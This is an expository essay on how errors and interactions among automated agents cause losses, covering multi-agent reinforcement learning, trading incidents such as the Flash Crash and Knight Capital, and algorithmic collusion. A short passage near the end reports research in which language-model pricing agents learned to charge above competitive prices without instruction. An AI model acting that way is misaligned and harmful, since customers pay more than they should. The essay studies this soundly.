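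## Evidence from multi-agent reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. When several agents train together, each one's reward depends on what the others do, so the others are part of the task it has to learn. They all explore, meaning they make action errors on purpose, and they keep changing their policies. An agent can therefore learn to treat an excellent action as bad because its partner hasn't yet learned the action needed to make it succeed.

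Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat list several reasons why independent reinforcement learners fail to coordinate, including their partners' exploration and changing policies, random rewards, and the choice between several equilibria. These problems have different remedies, but a low team score doesn't show which one caused the failure.

### How much exploration the best action can survive

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduces a small "climbing game" that shows two of these causes. Two agents each choose action 1, 2 or 3, and both receive the payoff in the table.

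| Row agent | Column agent plays 1 | Column agent plays 2 | Column agent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both playing 1 is the best outcome and an exact equilibrium. Both playing 2 is also an exact equilibrium, but it pays only 7.

Suppose the row agent means to play 1 but, with probability q, picks one of its three actions at random. If the penalty has size k (here 30), the column agent's average payoff is 11 − (22 + k)q/3 from action 1 and 11q/3 from action 3. The two are equal when q = 33/(33 + k). If the row agent explores more than that, the column agent does better by playing 3 and giving up on the best joint action.

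| Penalty | Exploration at which action 1 stops being worthwhile | Resulting action error | Average payoff from action 1 if the partner explores 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 52% | 35% | 10.1 |
| −100 | 25% | 17% | 9.0 |
| −300 | 10% | 7% | 5.6 |
| −1000 | 3.2% | 2.1% | −6.0 |

(The action error is lower than the exploration rate because a third of the random picks land on action 1 anyway. The row agent's own tolerance is slightly higher, at 58% for a penalty of −30.)

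Suppose the penalty is −1000 and both agents explore 5% of the time, so that each takes an unintended action 3.3% of the time. They then average about −22 if they aim for action 1 and about 4 if they aim for action 3. Even this small error rate makes them right to avoid action 1, and forgo the payoff of 11, for as long as they keep exploring.

### When the starting point is to blame

With the original penalty of −30, a pair that already played action 1 would keep playing it at any ordinary rate of exploration. The problem arises at the start of training, when both agents choose almost at random and the column agent averages 3.7 from action 3, −6.3 from action 1 and −7.7 from action 2. Action 3 also has the highest average payoff for the row agent.

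Claus and Boutilier's agents used Q-learning and explored less over time. Both first settled on action 3, which gives a reward of 5 but isn't an equilibrium. The table implies that the row agent gains by switching to action 2 once its partner explores less than 12% of the time, and that the column agent gains by switching too once the row agent explores less than 8% of the time. The agents switched in this order and stopped at action 2, which gives 7. An agent that then tries action 1 alone gets −30. If its partner plays only actions 1 and 2, action 1 does better than action 2 only when the partner plays action 1 at least 47% of the time.

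Once exploration has faded, neither agent has any regret, so the missing 4 points are ordinary inefficiency, even though errors early in training led the agents to the worse equilibrium. Better information didn't solve the problem either. Claus and Boutilier found that agents that watched their partner's actions and learned the payoff of every combination of actions performed much like agents that ignored each other.

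A designer could tell the two causes apart by starting the agents on the best joint action and letting them explore as usual. If they stay there, the starting point was the problem, but if they leave, exploration itself reduces their reward too much.

### Copying experts who never left the path

Agents can avoid much of this trial and error by imitating experts. In behavioural cloning, an agent learns to choose the action the expert chose in each recorded situation. Its action error, the difference between its choices and the expert's, is measured only in those situations.

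Suppose two experts play the earlier 200-round prisoner's dilemma by Radner's rule of cooperating until the other defects. Recordings of their play show only cooperation. A program that always cooperates matches the recordings perfectly, and two such programs earn 3 each per round, as the experts did. But a player can gain at most 2 over the whole game by defecting against an expert, compared with 2 in every round, or 400 in total, against the program. If one side defects in a round, the pair's total for that round falls from 6 to 5. If both defect, it falls to 2.

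Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, proved that the problem is general. They studied a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, as a navigation app does to drivers, and that learns from an expert mediator's recommendations. They compared it with the expert on two measures. The *value gap* is how much less an agent gets than under the expert when everyone follows the recommendations. The *regret gap* is the most an agent could gain by ignoring a recommendation, minus the most an agent could gain that way under the expert.

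In one of their games, the learner's recommendations lead to every situation and every action exactly as often as the expert's do, so the value gap is zero. Yet the regret gap grows in proportion to H, the number of steps in the game, because a disobedient agent can reach situations that the expert never visits, and the recordings don't show what the expert would have recommended there.

When the copy is only approximately right, with an average error of ε in the recorded situations, the bounds are

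- value gap: at most of order εH²;
- regret gap: at most of order εuH/β.

Here u is the most a single step can change an agent's payoff if the expert takes over afterwards, and β is the share of time the expert spends in the situation it visits least. Suppose there are 100 steps, ε = 0.0001 and u = 1, and ignore constants. The value gap is then at most about 1, on a scale where an agent can earn up to 100. The regret gap can be about 10 if β is 0.001, and if β is 0.0001, its bound rises to 100, the whole scale. β can shrink exponentially as the game gets longer, and if the expert never visits some situation, β is zero and the bound gives no information. Tang and colleagues constructed games in which the regret gap reaches its bound, so a better proof can't remove β.

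Collecting more recordings doesn't fix this. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano et al., 2025) proves that in some games no method that learns from recordings alone can succeed, even with unlimited data and complete knowledge of how actions change the situation. A follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher et al., 2025), shows a similar failure in a game with only three situations. The second agent can steer the game into a contest, but never does so against an expert because the expert would win. A copy of the expert has therefore never seen the contest and plays it badly, so the second agent can gain by starting it. Over H steps, the amounts the two agents could gain by switching to their best responses add up to at least (H − 1)/60 on average, whatever method trained the copies.

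Experiments show the same weakness. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) trained clones to imitate recorded equilibrium play in a race between two agents on a 3×3 grid. They tried three ways of describing positions to the learner. With two of them, the clones fitted the recordings perfectly but remained exploitable. With the third, a small neural network, the clones generalized to unseen positions and their exploitability fell to zero.

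Viano and colleagues also trained programs to play first in Connect4, where perfect play guarantees the first player a win. The table compares the win rates of a clone and of a program that could query a perfect solver in positions outside normal expert play.

| Opponent | Clone | Program that could ask the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the program | 0% | 21% |
| Solver with a little noise (level 2 of 5) | 5% | 60% |
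| Solver with the most noise (level 5) | 54% | 97% |

Because these games are zero-sum, the results measure how exploitable a program is, not how much a group loses. A large regret gap does no harm until some agent acts on it. The prisoner's dilemma example shows how the group can then lose as well.

Experts are safer to copy when each one's strategy is best whatever the others do. No agent then has a reason to depart from the recorded behaviour, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that no agent's regret exceeds 2nε/(1 − γ)² for n agents. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward one step later, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the game, and the bound grows with the square of that length. With two agents and γ = 0.99, payoffs span a range of 200, and guaranteeing regret of no more than 1% of that range requires an ε of at most 0.00005.

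In very large crowds of agents, the known guarantees can be weaker still. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) gives upper bounds on the loss from cloning that grow exponentially with the horizon when the crowd's behaviour changes the environment. Actual losses may be smaller than these bounds. The paper also proposes a training target based on the behaviour of the crowd of copies instead of the crowd of experts. With this target, the bound grows only with the square of the horizon.

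### Good teammates who fail with strangers

In self-play, a program learns by playing with copies of itself or with a fixed set of training partners. Researchers then test it in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The agents are equally skilled, and the runs often differ only in their random numbers.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the problem with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Two agents from different training runs have probably settled on different levers, and if each run picks one of the nine at random, such pairs earn 0.11 on average.

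The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a convention that agents may develop in self-play, in which hinting "blue" means the partner should play its leftmost card. A partner trained in another run will take the hint to be about blue cards, or about something else.

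Even agents trained to avoid such codes can score much lower with unfamiliar partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested agents trained with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' remedy, in three-player Hanabi. They scored 23.98 with their training partners, but only 17.36 when each player came from a different training run. With bots that imitate human players, they scored 12.18.

Current training methods still have the problem. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores, averaged over ten training runs, from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks sharing a kitchen must prepare and deliver soup. Each agent learned independently with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

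| Kitchen | With training partner | With a stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 26% |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 80% |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 86% |

### Amplified errors or incompatible conventions?

The loss in the lever game isn't amplification of small errors in the sense used here, because the agents' errors are already large when measured against the partner they actually have. Each agent has zero regret with the partner it trained with. With a stranger who pulls another lever, its regret is almost always the full prize of 1, because it could have won that by pulling the stranger's lever. Each training run found an exact equilibrium, but one agent's strategy from one equilibrium paired with another agent's strategy from a different equilibrium need not be close to any equilibrium.

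The two explanations also predict different effects of further training. More accurate training would reduce the loss if small errors caused it, but if conventions caused it, the loss would remain even after perfect training, as in the lever game.

Evidence from Hanabi suggests that conventions are the main cause of the gap between self-play and cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* trains agents in stages, and first-stage agents use no conventions. At every stage, the gap was significantly smaller than for Other-Play agents. The Off-Belief Learning agents also did better than Other-Play agents when paired with the bots that imitate people. If imprecise play were the main cause, removing conventions wouldn't help this much.

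Conventions may not explain everything. A stranger also leads an agent into situations that never came up in training, where it may choose poorly for the same reason a clone does. Comparing self-play with cross-play scores in the Overcooked results can't separate the two causes. Separating them would require knowing how well each agent could have done with that particular stranger, and how it plays in unfamiliar situations with a familiar partner.

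### Training that makes teams more robust

Other-Play discourages conventions based on labels by changing the labels during training. In each practice game, every agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the same problem. One agent's third lever may be its partner's seventh, so agreeing on "the third lever" no longer works. Choosing any of the nine levers with a reward of 1 now yields an average of 0.11, but both agents can still identify the lever with a reward of 0.9 under every relabelling, so they learn to choose it. They receive 10% less than they could have with a familiar partner, but about eight times as much with strangers as they would by choosing one of the other levers.

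Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play also raised Hanabi scores when independently trained agents were paired with each other and, in preliminary tests, with human partners. But it removes only conventions based on interchangeable labels, such as card colours, so agents can still develop a code based on something that relabelling doesn't change.

Separate developers would also write their own code, which might introduce further mismatches. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested 22 versions of Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative card game. The versions differed in details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule. The researchers dropped half of them for playing too poorly even with their own partners. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 with strangers trained by the same version and 4.85 with strangers trained by a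 different one, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that differences in coding details do little harm, but the study covers only one game and developers who have all agreed to use the same method.

Agents can also practise with a wider range of partners. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to teams of up to five agents, some of them unfamiliar to the rest. Agents trained with varied partners coordinated better than self-play agents, both within their own team and with unfamiliar agents. In the two-player kitchens, a method called state blocking scored highest with unfamiliar partners, with only a small drop from its scores with training partners.

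Noise in training can also help, although it drove agents away from the best action in the climbing game. Many algorithms give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random. Wolski and colleagues compared two sizes of bonus, and the larger one improved performance with every type of network they tried. They also cite earlier work showing that the size of the bonus affects how well agents play with unfamiliar partners. Bergerault and colleagues argue that such bonuses make imitation safer, because an agent's best response then changes gradually when its partner's behaviour changes slightly. Randomness that exposes agents to more of the game is useful if an occasional mismatch does little harm, but the climbing game's penalty of −1000 teaches them to avoid the best action.

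When mismatches carry a large penalty, agents can instead judge an action by the payoff it could achieve. Claus and Boutilier tested this in a game with two equally good ways to coordinate, each worth 10. Mixing them up brought a penalty of −10, and a safe option was worth 2 if both agents chose it. Agents with ordinary exploration sometimes settled on the safe option. Agents that valued each action at its best possible payoff did badly because they couldn't coordinate on one of the two good options. But when agents weighted that payoff by how likely their partner was to play its part, they reached one of the good options every time. This method requires agents to observe each other's actions and have time to learn from them, so it can't help agents that meet only once.

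## Evidence from automated trading and pricing

Programs that trade shares or set prices online mostly deal with other firms' programs, which they weren't trained alongside. Firms test their own software on past data or in ordinary conditions, but once it is in use, other firms' software reacts to it. Such a market can go wrong because many programs make small errors, because one firm makes a huge mistake, or because every program does what is best for its owner and still adds to the damage. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how well each program did by its own measure and whether the programs' reactions to one another increased the loss.

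### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, for about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked both new-copy prices daily and worked out how the sellers set them (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other seller raised its price to 1.270589 times the first one's.

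Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or 1.268, so they doubled about every three days. In ten rounds, the more expensive copy rose from $2.2 million to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the cheaper copy dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the more expensive one fell to $134.97. Under the same two rules, its price would have returned to the peak in only about 51 rounds.

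Prices rise without limit whenever the product of the sellers' factors, called the feedback gain of the pair, exceeds 1. The same rule holds for a longer chain in which each seller prices from the next and the last prices from the first. If the product is below 1, prices fall towards zero, and both would have drifted that way if the cheaper seller had undercut by 22% instead of 0.17%. Neither seller's rule tied the price to the cost of the book or to what buyers would pay. A $200 ceiling on the more expensive copy would have held the prices at $200 and $199.66.

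Both rules make sense for a book that costs about $100. Eisen supposed that the cheaper seller had a copy and wanted to price it just below the competition. The other seller had far more customer ratings and probably no copy, so it needed a price high enough to cover buying one if an order came in. At a million dollars, each seller was giving up any chance of a sale, so each seller's regret was no longer small. The case is good evidence of how quickly reactions can compound, but the damage was trivial because the most either seller lost was the sale of a $100 book.

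### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The report's account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract, then worth about $50,000, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

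High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very large numbers of contracts but hold few at any one time.

| New York time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 pm | After bad news about European debt, standing offers to buy had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned |
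| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders and others bought what the program sold, and the high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy sank to $58 million |
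| 2:45:28 | The exchange paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finished selling while the price was rising |
| 3:08 | The price was nearly back to its level before the drop |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In a normal market this keeps a large seller from overwhelming the buyers. But high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers, so the program sold faster.

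The program's selling could also feed on itself, because the program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, counting every resale, 9% of that volume would be more than one contract, and the program would speed up with no outside push. An earlier version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014), puts total trading at 14 times the size of the sale. Some of that trading would have happened anyway, so the amount caused by the program's sales is unknown.

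A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after an extreme price move, so that staff could check the data for errors. So many programs stopped at once that some shares had no real buyers. Sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers that a firm posts far from the market price only because it must quote something. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices.

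### Was each program reasonable?

The high-frequency traders' programs traded during the flash crash as they did on other days. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and compared, second by second, how their holdings moved with the price. The relationship did not change when prices collapsed. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and its combined holdings with the slower market makers stayed below 6,000. By 2:45 p.m. on the day of the crash, long-term sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers had bought.

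A limit on holdings protects the firm that sets it, and a firm that kept to its limit on 6 May made no obvious error. But because every firm kept to a small limit, the group couldn't absorb a large sale. Testing any one program on ordinary days would not have revealed this problem, since the program behaved the same way in the crash.

The selling program is harder to defend. The fund company had handled an earlier sale of at least this size by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. By 2:45 the program had sold contracts worth $1.9 billion in a falling market, so each 1% drop in the price it received cost the company about $19 million, a large sum but a small share of the sale.

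Interaction clearly enlarged the fall in prices. It is less clear that it caused a comparable loss of welfare, because a seller's loss from selling too low is the buyer's gain. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* concludes that such events shake some traders' confidence but probably do little harm to a market's ability to direct money and risk to the right places.

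### The dispute over causes

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business doubted the official account. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program never placed orders for immediate execution. If it only posted offers and waited for buyers, it could hardly have pushed the price down so fast. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's orders and found that half were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. They argued that the usual link between the E-mini and funds that hold the same shares may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found abnormal patterns in order flow hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile when the sale began.

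A trader also deliberately manipulated the market that day. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who worked from London, with placing large E-mini orders and cancelling them before anyone could trade against them. He pleaded guilty the next year. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When only about 100 contracts remain on offer at the best price, a fast program can take them all and then be first in line at the next price. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of all purchases that accepted a standing offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose. This practice moves prices a few milliseconds early in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up offers to buy when they are scarce,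 and slower market makers become less willing to post new ones.

The 2017 version is more cautious, describing how holdings and prices moved together without concluding which caused the other. The finding that fast traders' behaviour didn't change rules out a sudden malfunction, but the traders may still have done harm, because behaviour that is harmless when there are $6 billion of buy offers may be harmful when there are only $58 million.

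### August 2007, when many funds held the same positions

A similar spiral three years earlier took days instead of minutes. Quantitative equity funds use computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that movements of the whole market should hardly affect them. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful funds had record losses, although the main share indices moved normally on the 7th and 8th. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

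Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, in proportion to how far each share was from the average. The second row assumes leverage of 8:1, meaning that the fund's positions add up to eight times its capital.

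| | Tuesday 7th | Wednesday 8th | Thursday 9th | Friday 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| Leverage of 8:1 | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

A fund with that leverage would have lost a quarter of its capital in three days. Friday's rebound recovered much of that loss, but only for funds that had kept their positions, and many had already sold.

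Khandani and Lo take the rebound as a sign that the models still worked. They suggest that one or more large funds sold their holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and those funds then cut their own positions.

A rough calculation shows how that can reinforce itself. Suppose every fund keeps its leverage at 8:1, so a fund with $100 million of capital has $800 million in positions. If prices move against it by 1%, it loses $8 million. Its remaining $92 million supports only $736 million in positions, so it must close $64 million, or 8% of its holdings. If many funds hold the same shares, and closing 8% of their combined holdings moves prices by more than another 1%, each round of selling forces a larger one. No fund can calculate this amplification from its own books, because it depends on how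 much the others hold.

The high leverage had built up through individually reasonable decisions. In the simulation, the strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money competed for the same profits. To keep paying investors the 1998 return, a fund had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 9:1. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of strain when fixed-income funds collapsed in August 1998.

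In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the selling. They found signs of a small wave of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 pm. They also found signs that from 8 August, firms that normally buy from hurried sellers withdrew some of their money, which deepened the losses. They inferred all of this from simulated strategies, and they call their hypotheses speculative.

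If this explanation is right, the funds made a shared perception error by underestimating how many others held the same positions. Spreading their money over hundreds of shares gave little protection, because other funds had chosen the same shares. But part of the loss didn't depend on any error, because a fund whose lenders demand repayment has to sell, and it doesn't pay for the losses its sales cause elsewhere. The available data can't separate the effect of this ordinary inefficiency from the effect of the error.

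### Knight Capital, one firm's large error

Some automated disasters come from one firm's error rather than from interaction between agents. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a faulty software update (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The new code reused the signal that used to switch the function on.

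When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server sent orders continuously. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

Measured by frequency, this was a small action error, affecting one server and 212 orders. Its regret was over $2 million per order, and Knight bore the loss. A loss on this scale did not require other traders to react. The faulty orders did move the market, and in 37 of the stocks the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But the SEC notes that some of the other traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones.

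The remedies are also different. Knight could have prevented the loss on its own, for example by comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. In the Flash Crash, most firms' limits worked as intended, but their combined effect caused the trouble.

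### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or restricts trading after a large price move. The one that stopped the E-mini on 6 May acts when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price outside a fixed range, which was 6 index points, or about 0.6%. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, traders could place, change and cancel orders during the five-second pause, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it does every morning.

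In continuous trading, whoever sells first in a falling market gets the best price, so each program gains by selling before the others. In an auction, being a millisecond faster gains nothing because everyone trades at one price. The pause before the auction also gives slower buyers time to arrive.

The data fit this explanation. Before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 84,000 contracts net, and long-term buyers bought only 50,000. In the 23 minutes after it, sellers sold about 110,000 and buyers bought about as many. The fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed, and the price rose anyway, so the recovery did not depend on the selling ending. Still, this is one event with nothing to compare it to, and low prices might have attracted the same buyers without a pause.

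On the same afternoon, the firms' private pauses had the opposite effect. Each firm protected itself by withdrawing, but other people's sell orders kept arriving as the number of buyers fell. A pause by the exchange stops buyers and sellers together, so the regulators extended the idea to individual shares. From June 2010, if a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges halted trading in it for five minutes. The regulators later adopted price bands too, which block trades outside a permitted range and let the rest continue.

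Circuit breakers can also backfire if traders expect them. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 and 7 January. Once the first halt ended, holders had a strong reason to sell before a 7% fall closed the market. The regulator withdrew the scheme within the week. The E-mini pause gave traders no such reason to sell, because it lasted only five seconds and led straight to an auction. Short pauses are also less useful against a spiral like that of August 2007, because lenders would still be demanding repayment the next morning.

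### Learning programs that overcharge by mistake

Circuit breakers respond to sudden price moves, but programs that learn can gradually move prices away from the competitive level and keep them away from it, without any agreement between the programs' owners.

In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Hansen, Misra and Pai simulated competing sellers whose programs test different prices and increasingly charge the ones that earn most. In their model, a firm sells α − βp + γp′ units plus random noise, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. Hansen and colleagues point out that the program can't distinguish the rival's influence from noise because it doesn't take p′ as an input.

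This does no harm if the two programs test prices independently, because the rival's changes then average out. But if both tend to test high prices at the same time, each one finds that it loses few customers when it charges more. The customers stay because the rival has become expensive too. The program concludes that its customers don't mind high prices, and it raises its own. (The paper's abstract has the sellers *overestimating* their price sensitivity, which is right if it refers to the slope, a negative number that the error moves upwards.)

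A simple numerical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. In the Nash equilibrium both charge 3.33, while a monopoly owning both firms would charge 5. Suppose also that each firm's program estimates demand from small price tests and charges the price that appears most profitable. All amounts are per firm.

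| Correlation between the firms' tests | Estimated sales lost per unit of price | Price | Profit | Regret | Welfare lost compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 6.9 |

In the middle row, each firm's regret is only 2% of its profit, but the price is 20% above the equilibrium. Welfare, which here includes the customers, falls by about five times the firms' regret. Equilibrium pricing already lowers welfare by 5.6 per firm compared with giving the product away at its cost of zero, which is ordinary inefficiency.

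Neither firm has much reason to look for the mistake, because both earn more with it. If one of them randomised the timing of its tests, the correlation would disappear and both would drift back to 3.33.

Better data for each firm can make the market as a whole worse. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations, when noise in demand obscured the results of price tests, the programs' tests fell out of step and long-run prices were consistent with the Nash equilibrium. When the results were clear, the tests became correlated and prices ended up higher, in some cases as high as a monopoly's.

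### Learning to trade too cautiously

The finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a related effect in share trading. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), they simulated several traders who have private information about an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. When these traders trade more in total, the price reveals more of what they know and each of them earns less. If they all trade cautiously, they share a larger profit, but other investors do worse and prices are less accurate. The simulated traders learned to trade cautiously without communicating.

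The programs reached high profits in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, the programs could tell from prices whether someone had traded too aggressively, and they learned to respond to prices that suggested this by trading aggressively for a while. This works like the threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for that, and the high profits came from a flaw in how the programs learned. If a program trades aggressively and is unlucky, it lowers its estimate of how well that action pays and stops using it, so it never finds out that it was only unlucky. If it is lucky, it tries the action again and corrects its estimate.

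The bias can be strong even in a simple case. Suppose a cautious trade always earns 1, while an aggressive trade is equally likely to earn 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5. A program starts with aggressive trades and gives them up for good if their average profit so far ever falls below 1. There is a 62% chance that it will eventually give them up, even though they earn more on average. If all the traders use similar programs, they share this bias, and each trader's caution raises the others' profits.

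Critics doubt that results of this kind should be called collusion. The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that high prices in such simulations can come from poor exploration rather than clever strategies, and in 2024 they published a paper on the subject with a co-author, "Collusion by mistake". The cause matters to regulators because programs that punish competitors would keep doing so after further training, while programs that have merely learned badly might become competitive if they explored more. Simulated markets also stay stable for as long as training takes, which real markets rarely do.

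### Language models as traders

Language models are another source of shared errors, because many firms can build their trading agents on the same few models. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also warned that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and all sell under stress, as the quantitative funds did in 2007. The committee was describing a future risk and did not trace any past crash to such models.

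In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira simulated a stock market and instructed language models to act as value investors, market makers or trend followers. The models kept to their instructions even when this lost them money, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. A group of models with similar instructions may all persist with a losing strategy that a human trader might abandon.

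In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices for competing products. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to cooperate. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. An owner who only asks an agent to protect long-run profits may therefore get higher prices than expected, and the competitor's customers may also pay more.

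## Evidence from teams of language-model agents

The trading and pricing programs worked for rival owners. A team of language-model agents usually works for one owner on one task, so conflicting interests cause fewer of its problems. Each agent typically does part of the work and passes on its result. The most common mistake is an action error, such as a wrong calculation or an invented fact.

### A chain of steps

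If each step of a 100-step task succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects errors, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 500 steps, the probability falls to 0.7%.

Suppose a different agent handles each of the 100 steps and all of them want the task to succeed. The team would always succeed without errors, so errors cause the whole shortfall of 63 percentage points, and none of it is ordinary inefficiency. Yet if one agent stopped making errors and the others didn't change, the team's chance of success would rise by only 0.37 points. That gain is the agent's regret, and the team's loss is about 170 times as large. Regret is even more misleading in longer chains. In the 500-step task, it is below 0.01 points per agent because the team would still nearly always fail with one perfect member.

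Most experiments on language-model teams count failed tasks or false claims rather than measuring regret, because finding an agent's best response to its teammates would mean rerunning the task with every alternative response. The theorems about ε-equilibria therefore apply only loosely to these results.

Checking each step makes a long task more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and a checker catches 90% of those errors and makes the agent redo the steps. About 0.1% of steps then end up wrong, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. Taking a majority vote among three independent attempts at every step instead raises success to 97%. But if half of each agent's errors are shared by all three attempts, voting can't remove them, and success drops to about 60%.

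Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. Language models had previously gone wrong within a few hundred moves. The new system made over a million moves without an error. Each call to a model produced one move and included only the information needed for that move. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

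1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

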